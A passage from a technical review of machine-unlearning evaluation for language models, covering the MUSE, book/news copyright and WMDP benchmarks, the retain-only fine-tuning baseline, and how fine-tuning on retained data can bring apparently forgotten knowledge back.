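KnowMem, MUSE's measure of factual knowledge, uses questions that GPT-4 wrote about excerpts of up to 2,048 tokens. Each question has a short answer that appears word for word in the excerpt, and the score is the ROUGE between that answer and the model's. The utility score is KnowMem on retained text.

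KnowMem tests more than factual knowledge. One sample question in MUSE asks what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the expected answer is a line of dialogue from the book, "There's more in the frying pan." A model could know the plot well and fail this question. Another sample, from the fan wiki, asks which spell opens things and gives "Portuguese" as the answer, because the wiki page explains the spell's name as Portuguese for "open". A model that named the right spell would score zero.

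The third measure, PrivLeak, asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was in the training data. It uses a membership-inference score based on the tokens that the model finds least likely. For this score, AUC is the probability that a random forgotten passage looks less familiar to the model than a random holdout passage. PrivLeak compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

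PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained.

On the news corpus, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The original model's AUC is almost 0, because nearly every article to be forgotten is more familiar to it than an unseen one, and its PrivLeak is −99.8%. If unlearning made every one of those articles less familiar than any unseen one, the AUC would be 1 and PrivLeak about +113%. Lee and colleagues count PrivLeak values between −5% and 5% as success.

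PrivLeak is a poor measure of partial forgetting. Suppose every passage in the forget set has a loss of 1.0 and every holdout passage has a loss of 2.0. Raising the forget-set losses to 1.8 would remove 80% of the difference, but the passages would still rank in the same order, so PrivLeak would stay at −100%. Real losses overlap more than this, but a baseline that forgets a little would probably still score close to the original model.

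A ruined model can also have a good PrivLeak value. On the news corpus, gradient ascent came closest to the target, at 5.2%, but the model scored 0 on everything else, including the retained facts. On the book corpus, gradient ascent also reduced every other score to 0, but its PrivLeak was −25.0%, which by the benchmark's definition means it had forgotten too little.

### Losing the wording and keeping the facts

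The table gives Lee and colleagues' results for the reference models and the two methods that most clearly separate the two kinds of memory. All scores except PrivLeak range from 0 to 100.

| Corpus | Model | Forgotten passages (VerbMem) | Forgotten facts (KnowMem) | Retained facts (KnowMem) | PrivLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | −99.8% |
| News | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 0% |
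| News | Negative preference optimization with retain loss | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 105.8% |
| Books | Original | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | −57.5% |
| Books | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 | 0% |
| Books | Who's Harry Potter | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 | 56.5% |

After negative preference optimization, a milder variant of gradient ascent, the model almost never correctly continued the articles it was meant to forget. But it still answered most of the questions it had answered before, and the method closed only 30% of the gap in factual knowledge between the original and the retrained model.

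Who's Harry Potter trains a copy of the model further on the books. Then, when the model generates text, it lowers the probability of the words the copy favours. It closed 96% of the verbatim gap and 12% of the factual one. The 12% may be noise, since the 95% confidence interval for its factual score (48.6 to 62.8) overlaps heavily with the original model's (52.7 to 66.0).

Lee and colleagues found no method that removed the facts to be forgotten and kept the rest. Some methods lowered the score on those facts to the retrained model's level or below, but all of these also lost at least a third of their score on the retained facts, so the first drop was partly general damage to the model.

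### The missing row

Lee and colleagues compare eight methods, none of which is retain-only fine-tuning. Two are gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, each used alone, and four combine one of these with either a retain loss or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on retained text. The other two are Who's Harry Potter and task vectors. The task vector method trains the model further on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. A brief search of later papers that use MUSE also found no results for this baseline, though some may exist.

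The baseline would probably do little under the same conditions, because it would take few steps. Lee and colleagues timed their methods on batches of 32 inputs with 2,048 tokens each, or 65,536 tokens per step. At that size, one pass over the retained text available for training takes about 24 steps on the news corpus and about 3 on the books. Ten epochs, the most they allow, would be roughly 240 steps on the news and 30 on the books, at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵.

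The task-vector method left the model almost unchanged. Its VerbMem was 57.2 on the news and 99.7 on the books, and its PrivLeak was the same as the original model's on both.

A higher learning rate could change the prediction. *EvoMU* (2026) runs its MUSE experiments at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on the news and 1 × 10⁻³ on the books, 50 and 100 times the rate that Lee and colleagues use. A baseline row would mean little unless it listed the learning rate and the number of steps.

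### Reproducing copyrighted passages

The fullest evidence on the baseline and memorised text comes from *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Their method doesn't change the model's weights. A classifier detects prompts about the forgotten material, and the system corrupts those prompts before they reach the model. The paper compares this method with several that do change the weights, including retain-only fine-tuning, mainly on OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights.

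They used two forget sets, BBC articles from February 2024 and the first Harry Potter book, which they cut into chunks of up to 256 tokens. They first checked that the pretrained model could not reproduce the text. Then they fine-tuned it on each forget set for five epochs, with a batch size of 4 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, after which it could. This fine-tuned model is the original model for the experiment. The reference is the pretrained checkpoint, which was not fine-tuned on either the forget set or the retained text.

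To test a model, they prompt it, for example with an article's title, and compare the first 256 tokens it generates with the real text. They use four similarity scores. Besides ROUGE-L, these are METEOR, which also takes word order into account, SacreBLEU, which rewards matching runs of several words, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words. The average similarity gap is the mean absolute difference between the model's four scores and the reference model's. For OLMo-7B on the news, the calculation looks like this:

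| Score | Original model | Pretrained reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 99.7 | 73.2 | 26.5 |
| METEOR | 98.7 | 18.0 | 80.7 |
| ROUGE-L | 98.7 | 16.2 | 82.5 |
| SacreBLEU | 98.3 | 3.2 | 95.1 |
| Average similarity gap | | | 71.2 |

A gap of 0 means that the model's output resembles the real text exactly as much as the pretrained model's does. The gap is based on absolute differences, so output that resembles the text less also raises it. A model whose output scored zero on all four measures would have a gap of about 28 on the news.

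The baseline lowered the gap on the news from 71.2 to 48.5, but a model that produced nothing would be closer to the reference. On the book, it lowered the gap from 74.7 to 7.9. Utility, the average accuracy on eleven standard benchmarks, fell slightly, from 53.3 to 53.2 after the news run and from 52.6 to 50.2 after the book run. The pretrained model had scored 59.2, and neither run recovered the 6 or 7 points lost when the model first memorised the texts.

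These averages can hide text that the model still reproduces in full. If the baseline had erased a third of the articles from the model and left the rest intact, the gap on the news would be about 48. The gap of 7.9 on the book could come from a model that still recited about one chunk in ten, which would matter a great deal to a publisher.

On the book, the other methods' results also seem to come mostly from training on the retained text. Random mismatch, for example, adds training on random text to the retain loss. It ended with a gap of 8.2, a utility of 50.4 and a perplexity of 6.9, almost the same as the baseline's 7.9, 50.2 and 7.3. The perplexity is measured with a model that has memorised the book, so a high value means that the output does not read like the book. Gradient difference reached a smaller gap, 2.5, with nearly the same utility and perplexity.

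### Why the news and the book came out so differently

Liu and colleagues trained the optimisation-based methods, including the baseline, for five epochs and tuned the learning rate among 1 × 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵. They repeated the experiment on 18 other models. The table adds the news results for the first three of these, in the paper's order. The third is probably GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion weights.

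| Model and text | Original: ROUGE-L | Original: gap | Baseline: gap | Share of gap closed | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B, book | 98.3 | 74.7 | 7.9 | 89% | 52.6, 50.2 |
| OLMo-7B, news | 98.7 | 71.2 | 48.5 | 32% | 53.3, 53.2 |
| Gemma-2B, news | 85.6 | 60.3 | 9.9 | 84% | 53.4, 52.7 |
| Gemma-7B, news | 97.6 | 69.4 | 21.0 | 70% | 51.7, 50.7 |
| GPT-J (probably), news | 94.4 | 67.8 | 15.5 | 77% | 47.5, 47.3 |

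The baseline closed at least 70% of the gap on news articles for all three of the other models. The OLMo-7B results, where it worked on novels but not on news, therefore don't show that news is harder for the baseline in general. Explaining the OLMo-7B news result requires identifying what was different about that run.

The kind of retained text cannot be the reason if the baseline trained on the same collections as the prompt classifiers, as it presumably did. For the classifiers, Liu and colleagues used English articles from a large news collection as the retained counterpart to the BBC articles, and snippets from other books as the counterpart to Harry Potter. The retained text would then have matched the genre of the forget set in both cases, and every model in the news experiment would have had the same retained articles.

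The number of steps does not explain it either. The classifier's training data contained 8,949 retained news items. If the baseline went through that many articles five times in batches of 4, it took about 11,200 steps. That is roughly four times as many as the model had needed to memorise the forget set and far more than the 225 steps of the TOFU run. The count would be nearly the same for OLMo-7B and Gemma-7B. For the book, it could be between half and four times as many, depending on how Liu and colleagues divided the retained snippets.

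The learning rate is the most likely cause. The search covered a fivefold range of rates, and on the image classifiers a higher rate raised forgetting from almost nothing to half. The OLMo-7B news run also lost the least utility in the table, as one would expect from a low learning rate, though the third model lost only slightly more and forgot much more.

Another possibility is that the baseline removes less from a model that has memorised the text more thoroughly. In the four news runs, the more a model had memorised the articles, the less it forgot, from Gemma-2B, which had memorised them least, to OLMo-7B, which had memorised them most. But OLMo-7B had memorised the book about as well as the news and forgot nearly all of it. Four runs are also too few to separate the effect of memorisation from other differences between the models.

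### How fragile exact copying is

A small disturbance of the weights can have a large effect on the reproduction of a long passage. To recite 256 tokens, a model has to choose the right token 256 times in a row, and after one wrong word it may drift into a different text. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model slip at any given token with probability s, and that everything after the first slip is lost. The expected share of the passage that the model recites is then

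(1/256) × (1 − s)(1 − (1 − s)²⁵⁶) / s.

A model that slips at one token in 1,000 still recites 88% of the average passage, and one that slips at one in 100 recites 36%. By this simple estimate, OLMo-7B's remaining gap on the news, 68% of the original, corresponds to a slip at about one token in 300, and its remaining gap on the book, 11% of the original, to about one in 28. Although the two runs look very different in the results table, the model would still choose the memorised token more than 96% of the time in both.

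Such slips spoil short answers much less often. With a slip at one token in 28, a four-token answer would still be right about 86% of the time. This assumes that slips are spread evenly and are as common in answers as in passages, which nobody has tested here. A model may retain names and dates better than the choice between "said" and "replied", in which case more of the facts would survive. It may also retain them worse, because a fact that appeared in one article has less support elsewhere in the training data than the grammar of the sentence around it.

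The fall from 74.7 to 7.9 should be interpreted with care, mainly because the measure includes no questions about the books' content. Liu and colleagues wanted to prevent users from extracting copyrighted passages, and it is the right measure for that purpose, but it cannot show whether the fine-tuned model had also forgotten who the characters are or what happens to them. The same drop would appear if the retained novels had taught the model to write in a different style without changing its knowledge of the story. The results from TOFU suggest that much of the knowledge would remain.

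### Measuring facts about a famous book

Adding questions about Harry Potter to the experiment would not settle the matter, because the pretrained reference may already know the answers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the book could have been in the pretraining data, although their models showed little sign of reciting it. Summaries, reviews and fan pages also repeat the plot. *LUME*, a benchmark that includes invented creative documents, raises the same objection to real books in general, since the information to be removed may also appear in documents the model is allowed to keep.

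Whether MUSE's factual knowledge measure can separate the original model from the retrained one depends on the starting model. On the book corpus, Lee and colleagues found that the original model scored 59.4 and the retrained model 28.9 when both started from ICLM-7B. *Revisiting the Past* uses Llama-3.1-8B on the same corpus and leaves the measure out because the two models' scores on the forgotten facts did not differ significantly. The most likely reason is that Llama-3.1-8B had learned many of these facts in pretraining. A baseline that did nothing would match the retrained model on such a test, as the untouched networks did on the hard image sets.

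The fan wiki also complicates the baseline on MUSE because its pages restate many facts from the books to be forgotten. Training on these pages could make the model less likely to reproduce the books' wording while improving its recall of the story. The paraphrase experiment on TOFU raised the same problem.

News is a better test of factual forgetting. Most of the models Liu and colleagues used had finished pretraining before February 2024, so any detailed knowledge of the articles had to come from the fine-tuning. Asking the pretrained, original and fine-tuned models questions about the articles would show how much of the fall from 69.4 to 21.0 on Gemma-7B was a loss of information. The fine-tuned Gemma model still had a ROUGE-L of 40.6 on the articles, compared with 17.4 for the pretrained one, so even some of the wording remained.

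## WMDP: knowledge acquired in pretraining

In TOFU, MUSE and the news and book experiments, researchers taught a model the material shortly before trying to remove it. But a model picks up dangerous knowledge during pretraining, from texts that nobody has listed. The main benchmark for removing such knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*.

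### What the questions measure

WMDP consists of four-option multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. An early version of the paper lists 4,157 questions, but later counts differ.

Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues asked about knowledge close to the hazardous kind, such as its precursors and components. They also left out questions that experts flagged as sensitive. The score is therefore a proxy for hazardous knowledge. A low-scoring model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high-scoring one may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps. To test the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions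 that they had withheld as too sensitive. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest probability. Pure guessing scores 25%, so accuracy overstates what a model knows. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

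a = k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

The table applies this to Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with 7 billion weights that many WMDP papers use in their experiments. The last column uses the scores that Liu and colleagues report.

| Subject | Accuracy, Li and colleagues | Accuracy, Liu and colleagues | Estimated share known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 65.5% | 64.2% | 52% |
| Chemistry | 44.2% | 48.3% | 31% |
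| Cybersecurity | 42.9% | 43.1% | 24% |

In cybersecurity, an unlearning method has only about 18 points of accuracy to remove. The correction for guessing is crude, since a model can often rule out some options without knowing the answer, but some correction is necessary. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025), which compares almost 30 further-trained models with their starting checkpoints, also adjusts its measures of forgetting for chance.

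The two papers report chemistry scores four points apart for the same untouched model. Different versions of the question set may explain this. Chemistry also has the fewest questions, 412 in the early version, which gives its score a standard error of about 2.5 points. If a baseline lowered a score by a point or two, researchers could not detect the drop unless they had also scored the original model on the same questions.

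### No retrained model to compare with

The proper reference for WMDP would be Zephyr-7B with its pretraining repeated on text without the hazardous material. That would cost far too much for an unlearning experiment, and the developer of its base model, Mistral-7B, has not published the pretraining text. Researchers therefore set a target accuracy in advance. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) measures the target on a retrained model for some benchmarks, but sets it at 25% for WMDP, the accuracy of random guessing. Liu and colleagues also count accuracy near random guessing as success.

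Random guessing on WMDP's four-choice questions scores 25%. Using that score as the target for unlearning requires complete loss of knowledge, and a retrained model would probably score higher. A model that had read ordinary biology textbooks but nothing hazardous could still rule out some wrong options. If it ruled out one option on every question and guessed among the other three, it would score 33%. If it ruled out two, it would score 50%. An unlearned model that scores 35% might therefore have lost everything that filtering would have kept out, or it might still hold some of it. Testing models pretrained on filtered text could show what score to expect from a retrained model.

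The forget set is also looser than in the strict definition. For biology, it consists of the research papers that Li and colleagues used to write the questions. For cybersecurity, they collected passages from GitHub by keyword search and filtered them with a language model. Nobody knows whether Zephyr learned the answers from these documents or from textbooks and reviews that repeat them.

### Why the retained text is an encyclopedia

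Li and colleagues collected retained text that resembles the forget set. For biology, they sampled general papers, leaving out those in the forget set and any with hazardous keywords. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for subjects such as databases, operating systems and web development.

They then decided not to use either collection, because their unlearning method worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the forget set, so that training on it would not teach the model the removed knowledge again. They used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead, and most later work has done the same. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) uses WikiText because its content is "presumed unrelated to the forget set", and *RA²* (2026) still uses it by default. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), however, reports that the original corpora and WikiText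 were hard to use with methods other than RMU, especially for biology. Its retain set was half WikiText and half questions and answers that a language model had written from the subject-specific retained text.

On WMDP, retain-only fine-tuning usually means a short run on encyclopedia articles. The unlearning methods it would be compared with also train on little data. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) trains for 500 steps on batches of 4 texts with at most 500 tokens each. A baseline with the same settings would train on at most 1 million tokens, which is a millionth of a trillion-token pretraining run. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* uses 800 samples of 512 tokens for RMU, or about 410,000 tokens, and 2,000 steps for negative preference optimization.

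Fine-tuning on WikiText would still change the weights. On TOFU, the original model gives the retained answers a probability close to 1, so their gradient almost vanishes. No model predicts every next word of an encyclopedia article that confidently, so the loss on WikiText and its gradient stay well above zero. The effect on the hazardous knowledge depends on the inner product of the forget and retain gradients, ⟨g_F, g_R⟩. This should be small for unrelated articles, though it may be slightly positive because predicting any English text draws on the same grammar and vocabulary. To a first approximation, the baseline should leave the WMDP score unchanged.

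If the retain set consists of general biology papers, the inner product is more likely to be clearly positive, because those papers explain many of the concepts the questions rely on. The same baseline could then raise the biology score. A WMDP result for "fine-tuning on the retain set" would therefore mean little unless the paper specified the retained text.

Weight decay contributes almost nothing here either. At the settings of *Beyond Forgetting*, it would shrink an unused weight by 0.05%.

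### The row that the tables leave out

Liu and colleagues report results for the retain-only fine-tuning baseline on news and books, but not on WMDP. On WMDP, they compare the original Zephyr with a prompt that tells the model to answer wrongly, four methods that change the weights, and their own method. Li and colleagues do not report the baseline either, and neither does *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning*. A brief search found no other paper that reports the baseline's score on WMDP, though one may exist, so its effect there has to be inferred from other results.

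The design of RMU, the most common method, may help explain the omission. Its retain loss penalises the squared distance between the model's activations on retained text and those of a frozen copy of the original model, rather than training the model to predict that text. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the distance and its gradient are both zero. Shkabrii and colleagues, whose method uses the same kind of term, point out that the model stays unchanged when the weight on forgetting is zero. Researchers who switched off RMU's forgetting term would therefore get the original model back. To produce the baseline, they would have to replace the retain loss with ordinary cross-entropy.

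Zephyr's chat training is another obstacle. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found Zephyr difficult to fine-tune on plain text and switched to Mistral-7B. A baseline run on WikiText might make Zephyr worse at answering in the expected format, which would lower its WMDP score even if it kept the knowledge.

Chemistry offers one indirect clue because it is an accidental control. Li and colleagues applied every method only to biology and cybersecurity, as they were not sure that removing chemistry knowledge would be worth the harm to general ability. The table gives their results for Zephyr. MMLU is a broad academic exam, also multiple-choice with four options per question.

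| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry (not targeted) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.5% | 42.9% | 44.2% | 58.5% |
| LLMU, a variant of gradient ascent | 59.5% | 38.2% | 39.3% | 45.2% |
| SCRUB, which pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's | 43.4% | 37.3% | 39.6% | 51.9% |
| SSD, which shrinks weights that matter most to the forget set | 55.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% | 41.5% |
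| CUT, an early form of RMU | 29.3% | 24.9% | 40.5% | 57.0% |

LLMU lowered the biology score by 6.0 points, but it also lowered chemistry by 4.9 and MMLU by 13.3, so its apparent forgetting was mostly general damage. CUT lowered biology nearly to chance but preserved most of the chemistry score. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern for RMU on three models, where chemistry fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. Hazardous chemistry knowledge, which was not targeted, thus largely survived even when training deliberately disrupted two neighbouring subjects. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles with no forgetting term seems unlikely to remove more. The comparison is imperfect because RMU changes only a few layers and its retain loss keeps activations close to their original values, while the baseline could change every weight.

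Gradient difference adds gradient ascent on hazardous text to the baseline's objective. *Representation-Guided Parameter-Efficient LLM Unlearning* reports that, among settings that kept at least 95% of the MMLU score, gradient difference at best lowered Zephyr's biology score from 64.7% to 58.0% and its cybersecurity score from 44.5% to 37.3%. Under the same constraint, fine-tuning on retained data alone should lower these scores by less, because it lacks the gradient ascent.

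The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' news and book experiments, because their utility score tests abilities the models acquired in pretraining. The baseline lowered that score by at most 2.4 points, so the training that disrupted recently memorised passages barely affected what the models had learned before.

Some of this contrast comes from the measures, since exact recitation is lost much more easily than the ability to answer a multiple-choice question. The benchmarks also test broad abilities that ordinary text keeps exercising, whereas an obscure fact about a virus rarely comes up and might fade faster. But if biology accuracy also fell by 2.4 points, Zephyr would still score far above chance.

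### Facts taught shortly before the test

The contrast leaves it unclear whether results on TOFU and MUSE carry over to pretraining knowledge. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, argues that they may not, because pretraining knowledge may be much harder or easier to unlearn. Its test therefore includes celebrities the model already recognised.

Deeb and Roger (2024) make the most telling comparison in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Three of their four datasets test knowledge from pretraining, including WMDP questions and the years of historical events. For the fourth, they invented names, gave each a random birthday, and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. They then applied unlearning methods, such as gradient difference, and tested whether the information was still in the weights. For the birthdays, they retaught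 the model some of the pairs and questioned it about the others. One person's birthday doesn't help in guessing another's, so a model that had lost the facts should still fail on the others.

They also tested that assumption. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same procedure, so the pairs share little information.

At first, no method removed much of the information on any of the four datasets. Then a reviewer noticed that some names in the birthday data appeared more than once, with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger corrected the data and ran the experiment again. This time they could not recover the birthdays, so unlearning seemed to have removed them from the weights. The results for the three pretraining datasets did not change. Deeb and Roger concluded that invented facts, taught by fine-tuning as in TOFU, probably make unlearning look more reliable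 than it is. They noted that this conclusion rests on one dataset, although several fine-tuning and unlearning runs gave the same result.

The experiment does not fully separate two plausible explanations. One is that random birthdays are isolated facts that nothing else in the model depends on, so a method can delete them cleanly. But the years of historical events are also fairly isolated, and unlearning did not remove those.

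The other explanation is that fine-tuning makes a recent and shallow change to the weights, which further training can easily undo. Deeb and Roger found some evidence for this. When they taught the birthdays by changing one group of layers and then ran gradient ascent on other layers, the information survived. Unlearning apparently worked only when it could change the same weights that had just been trained on the facts. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) calls the effect "reverse fine-tuning" and sets up matched comparisons, such as real landmarks learned in pretraining against fictitious ones taught by researchers. A cleaner test would scatter invented facts through a pretraining corpus, which would keep them isolated but make them neither recent nor shallow. This would take a lot of compute, because each fact would have to appear often enough for the model to learn it.

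If the second explanation is right, it matters more for retain-only fine-tuning than for other methods, because this baseline can remove knowledge only by disturbing it, and a shallow, recent change should be the easiest to disturb. Its best result on text, on the Harry Potter book, came from a model that had only just memorised the passages. Pretraining knowledge has usually survived a great deal of later training. Conditions on TOFU therefore probably favoured the baseline, yet it hardly changed the model's preference for true facts there.

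Teaching a model the material first also makes an unlearning method's effect on general ability hard to measure, because the model is already damaged when unlearning begins. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, followed the preparation steps of TOFU and MUSE's news corpus and found that the models' accuracy at following instructions dropped substantially before any unlearning. The same happened to Liu and colleagues' OLMo-7B. WMDP avoids the problem because it needs no preparation, which is one reason Fan and colleagues chose it for their study of twelve unlearning methods, none of which is retain-only fine-tuning.

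Fan and colleagues also find that multiple-choice accuracy often overstates how well unlearning has worked, because it does not measure what a model writes when it answers freely. They add open-ended questions to the evaluation. A baseline run on WMDP would need such questions too, along with chemistry and MMLU scores so that a reader could tell the loss of hazardous knowledge from a general decline.

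## When retained data brings forgotten knowledge back

In the experiments so far, retain-only fine-tuning started from a model that still had the target knowledge. Researchers have also applied it to models from which another method had apparently removed that knowledge, and much of the knowledge often came back. This is a form of relearning, in which further training recovers apparently forgotten knowledge. Deeb and Roger's test retaught the model some of the forgotten facts, but in the experiments below, training on retained data alone was often enough to cause relearning.

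### Unusual airplanes

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, in *From Dormant to Deleted*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs, then tried to make it forget 500 of the 5,000 airplane photographs. They picked the least typical airplanes, using existing scores of how typical each image is. A network retrained without typical or randomly chosen airplanes still labels nearly all of them correctly, so there is nothing to recover. The network retrained without the atypical ones labeled slightly fewer than half of them correctly.

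Each unlearning method ran for 100 epochs, and the resulting network was then fine-tuned on the retain set alone for 10 epochs at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵. Three methods were especially vulnerable to this fine-tuning: SCRUB, random relabelling and Circuit Breakers, which pushes the network's internal representations of the forget set away from the original ones. All three had lowered accuracy on the forgotten airplanes to roughly the retrained network's level, but fine-tuning on the retain set raised it to nearly 100%.

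The same fine-tuning barely changed the retrained network. It had already learned what it could about the missing airplanes from the retained images, which was enough to classify fewer than half of them correctly. The rest of the recovered accuracy almost certainly came from traces of the forget set that unlearning had left in the weights.

Siddiqui and colleagues also tested 500 atypical images drawn from all ten classes. Many methods again recovered to nearly 100% accuracy, while the retrained network's accuracy stayed very low. In the airplane test, there could have been a simpler explanation: unlearning had made the network less likely to answer "airplane", and the 4,500 retained airplanes corrected this. That explanation doesn't fit the second test, because the atypical images don't share a label.

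The effect was smaller on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. SCRUB's accuracy on the forget set rose from 85.7% to 93.4%, while the retrained network's fell from 67.5% to 63.5%. SCRUB's accuracy was already far above the retrained network's before the extra training.

On CIFAR-10, a simple membership-inference attack gave little indication of the weakness in two of the three most vulnerable methods. Its accuracy was 51.6% for SCRUB and 55.0% for Circuit Breakers, close to the 52.2% for the retrained network (chance is 50%). For the third method, random relabelling, it was 94.8%.

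### Names on TOFU

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked which training data brings forgotten knowledge back. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all 200 TOFU authors and made it forget ten of them, using gradient ascent, negative preference optimization or SCRUB. They then tested whether the model could still give a forgotten author's full name from details such as birthplace and date of birth. An answer counted only if it contained the exact name.

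They compared two sets of questions for the further training:

- The first set asked about the same forgotten authors but not for their names, for example in which city Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born.
- The second set asked for the full names of retained authors, in the same form as the test questions.

In one comparison, training on the first set recovered none of the missing names at any of the four checkpoints, even though that set comes from the forget set and contains the names. Training on the second set, which is part of the retain set, recovered 20% of the names after 11 steps, 80% after 23 and 70% after 47. TOFU's retrained model recovered none with either set, so the questions themselves did not reveal the names.

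Yoon and colleagues attribute this recovery to the form of the sentences. TOFU's answers share fixed phrases, such as "The full name of the author is", and unlearning raised the loss on these phrases more than on the names. To check this, they gave an unlearned model the start of each answer, up to the name, and it produced the correct name for about 90% of the questions. Training on retained questions of the same form repairs the fixed phrases, and the model can then produce the names again.

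When the forgotten questions were paraphrased into varied forms before unlearning, retained questions no longer brought the names back after 50 or more steps of gradient ascent. The earlier recovery therefore depended on how the names had been unlearned.

The second set is a hand-picked part of the retain set. The baseline would train on all 3,800 retained questions in this task, most of which don't ask for a name, so any recovery would probably be slower. Kim, Lee and colleagues may also have found little overlap between forgotten and retained gradients on TOFU because they compared facts about the forgotten authors with retained facts in general, rather than with questions of the same form.

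A second experiment used knowledge that Llama-2-7B had acquired in pretraining. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter questions, Yoon and colleagues trained the model on similar questions about other fictional worlds, such as one about Frodo Baggins's birthday. Its scores on ten Harry Potter questions recovered strongly, sometimes exceeding their level before unlearning. Training on a text about Harry Potter that answered some of the ten questions had little effect.

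This result is weaker evidence than the one on TOFU. GPT-4o scored how well each reply answered the question, and a score above the original model's suggests the training also improved the style of the answers. The experiment also had no retrained model to show what a model that had never read about Harry Potter would learn from the other fictional worlds.

### Facts about real events

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, ran a test closer to the baseline by retraining each unlearned model on the exact retain set used during unlearning. The target knowledge came from pretraining and consisted of 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. A fact counted as forgotten only if none of the phrasings they tried got the model to reveal it, so the scores are sensitive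 to small amounts of recovery.

The retain set had 425 to 450 questions per topic. Some were close to the topic, such as questions about the Challenger shuttle that didn't involve the disaster, and others had the same form as the forgotten questions. Peleg and colleagues unlearned all four topics at once, then fine-tuned on the retained questions for 10 epochs, with a learning rate high enough for every model to answer more than 90% of them correctly.

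The table gives the share of target facts that each model revealed after this training, for the two most resistant methods. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea" to forgotten questions while keeping its original predictions on retained ones. JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' improved version, trains the model to refuse in a complete sentence, even partway through an answer.

| Model | JensUn | JensUn++ |
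|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 18% | 11% |
| Ministral-3-3B | 45% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20% | 12% |

After unlearning with JensUn++, each of the three models revealed at most 10% of the facts. Fine-tuning on retained questions alone therefore raised Ministral's share by at least 13 percentage points. Most of the forgetting survived, since the original Llama and Ministral models revealed 95% and 88% of the facts.

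A separate test on the Challenger disaster shows that a good score before relearning can mean little. Llama revealed none of the 25 facts after unlearning with either of two versions of JensUn++. After relearning, it revealed 4 with the standard version and 11 with a version that lacked the procedure for balancing the forgetting and retain losses.

Peleg and colleagues got a different result when they unlearned the four topics one after another. After the fourth topic, Llama still revealed nothing about the first three, although the later stages had included training on retained questions. But those stages also trained the model to refuse questions about a new topic, which probably reinforced the earlier refusals, so they do not show what retained data does alone.

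### How retained data restores an answer it does not contain

A model with two weights can reproduce this pattern. Suppose the original weights are (2, 3), the retained example is (1, 0) with answer 2, and the forgotten example is (1, 1) with answer 5. The retained answer depends only on the first weight, while the forgotten answer depends on both. In TOFU's terms, the first weight corresponds to the fixed phrases and the second to the name.

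Retraining without the forgotten example gives (2, 0), which predicts 2 for it. An unlearning method can match that prediction without removing the information stored in the second weight. Every gradient on the forgotten example is a multiple of (1, 1), so the method shifts both weights by the same amount. Lowering each by 1.5 gives (0.5, 1.5), which also predicts 2. The table shows the effect of fine-tuning on the retained example from each starting point.

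| Starting point | Weights before | Forgotten answer before | Weights after | Forgotten answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 3) | 5 | (2, 3) | 5 |
| Unlearned model | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | (2, 1.5) | 3.5 |
| Retrained model | (2, 0) | 2 | (2, 0) | 2 |

The unlearned and retrained models make the same prediction on the forgotten example until fine-tuning corrects the first weight. A model unlearned by changing only the first weight, to give (−1, 3), would also predict 2, and fine-tuning would then restore the full answer of 5.

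At the unlearned weights, with half the squared error as the loss, the forget gradient is g_F = (−3, −3) and the retained gradient is g_R = (−1.5, 0). Their inner product is 4.5, which is positive, so a small gradient step on the retained loss also lowers the forget loss. Yoon and colleagues found the same kind of alignment on TOFU. In the unlearned model, the gradient for the forgotten names was much more similar to the gradient for retained name questions than to the gradient for other questions about the forgotten authors.

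Methods that combine gradient ascent with a retain loss tend to create this alignment themselves. They minimise −L(D_F; θ) + λL(D_R; θ), and if training settles, the gradient of that sum is zero. Then g_F = λg_R, and

⟨g_F, g_R⟩ = λ‖g_R‖²,

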